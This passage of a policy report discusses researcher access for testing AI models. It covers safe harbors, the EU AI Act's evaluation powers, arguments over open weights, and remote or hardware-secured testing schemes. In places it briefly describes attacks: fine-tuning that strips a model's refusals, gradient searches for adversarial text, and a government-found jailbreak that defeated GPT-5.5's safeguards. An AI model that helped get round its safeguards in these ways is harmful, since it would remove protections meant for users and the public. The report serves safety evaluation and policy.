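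Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors" for good-faith safety research, which are promises or laws that protect researchers who follow agreed practices. They would make the protection conditional so that it doesn't excuse people who cause harm. A provider's promise not to close researchers' accounts would help with tests that need only the model's outputs, but it wouldn't give researchers gradients or keep old versions available.

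Employees who help outsiders may need protection too. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration. He thinks the dismissals, justified or not, could discourage others from talking to assessors.

European law goes further than voluntary agreements. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include large language models. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model to investigate risks on a European scale, or to assess compliance when the provider's documents aren't enough. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

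The article doesn't name weights or gradients, though its wording is probably broad enough to include them. It gives the power to the Commission and not to researchers in general, so a university team that wants to study how typos affect a closed model gains nothing directly.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can choose to sign, also calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues think this means roughly AL1 at minimum, including the 20 working days, but they admit the code is open to interpretation. An older law, the Digital Services Act, gives some researchers access to data. Cen and Alur cite it as a precedent, but its audit rules apply to very large online platforms and search engines.

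### Should weights be open?

Publishing a model's weights gives attackers the same access that testers want. Attackers can run gradient searches and try as many edits as they like without anyone noticing. They can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of a language model's safety training. If someone later finds a serious fault, the developer can release a better version but can't recall the old one.

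Supporters of open weights can reply that defenders get the same advantages. Most of what researchers know about how typos disrupt a language model comes from open models, and so does the work on adversarial training and varied tokenisation. Anyone can repeat those experiments, and a hospital or school that runs an open model can retrain it on the mistakes its users make.

The attacker's advantage matters when someone is trying to make the model fail, but not when the error is accidental. A spammer gains a lot from having a copy of a spam filter's model, because they can test thousands of wordings in private and send only the one that works. A student who mistypes a question has no use for the model's gradients, but benefits if researchers can use them to improve the model.

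The strongest argument for closed models is that their providers can act after release by patching the model, adding a filter and blocking suspicious accounts. A provider might also notice someone sending dozens of versions of the same request. But an attacker can spread the queries over several accounts, or prepare the examples on an open model first. Monitoring also does little to help people whose ordinary typos produce wrong answers.

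Outsiders can't easily check whether a patch works. In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found a jailbreak that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards, and that finding it took six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version. OpenAI may well have been right, but the public had to rely on its account, even though a government body with the skills to check it had been testing the same model.

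Hiding the weights is a weak defence on its own, since Nasr and colleagues' search for adversarial text didn't need them. Someone could also steal the weights and run the model without the provider's filters or monitoring. Brundage and colleagues say that thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two leading AI companies.

When the concern is wrong answers on ordinary tasks, the case for open models seems stronger, because closed providers' main advantages do little to prevent these errors and researchers need the weights to study and fix them. When a model could help someone cause serious harm, it matters much more that nobody can recall the weights once they are published. The same model can raise both concerns, so several proposals would let outsiders examine a model without publishing its weights.

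### Ways to test a model without publishing it

The most familiar option is for testers to work at the developer's offices, on its machines, under confidentiality agreements. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts from about 80 countries. They also argue that auditors may leak less than employees do, since AI companies regularly hire researchers from their competitors.

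A custom interface could let testers work remotely. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box access" for an interface that runs any analysis a tester chooses but doesn't let them copy the parameters. Such an interface is hard to build because some results could indirectly reveal the parameters. For example, a tester who received the products of weights and internal states might be able to calculate the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a process for settling disputes when a developer objects to a particular request.

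In another version, the developer gives testers a mock model and mock data, which they use to write and debug their test before submitting it to run on the real model. To test altered text, they could submit a gradient search and a set of exam questions, and get back only the altered questions that made the model fail. Anyone could then check those failures by sending the same questions to the public product. If the search found no failures, they would have to trust the developer or some technical check.

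Secure hardware could provide part of that check. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used protected areas of a graphics processor so that neither had to reveal its material to the other. The trial has so far covered only small systems that aren't in commercial use.

Open models can also stand in for closed ones. Cen and Alur suggest that auditors add evidence from related open models to what they learn from a closed model's outputs. The closest available match is a pair from the same developer, such as OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-120b and closed GPT-5-mini. A researcher could use gradients to look for the cause of wrong answers in GPT-OSS-120b, then test whether that explanation predicts which new questions GPT-5-mini gets wrong.

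Even closely related models can have different weaknesses, as Dubrovsky and colleagues found with two small Llama models. A stand-in model can therefore suggest weaknesses to look for in a closed model, but only a test on the closed model can show whether it has them.
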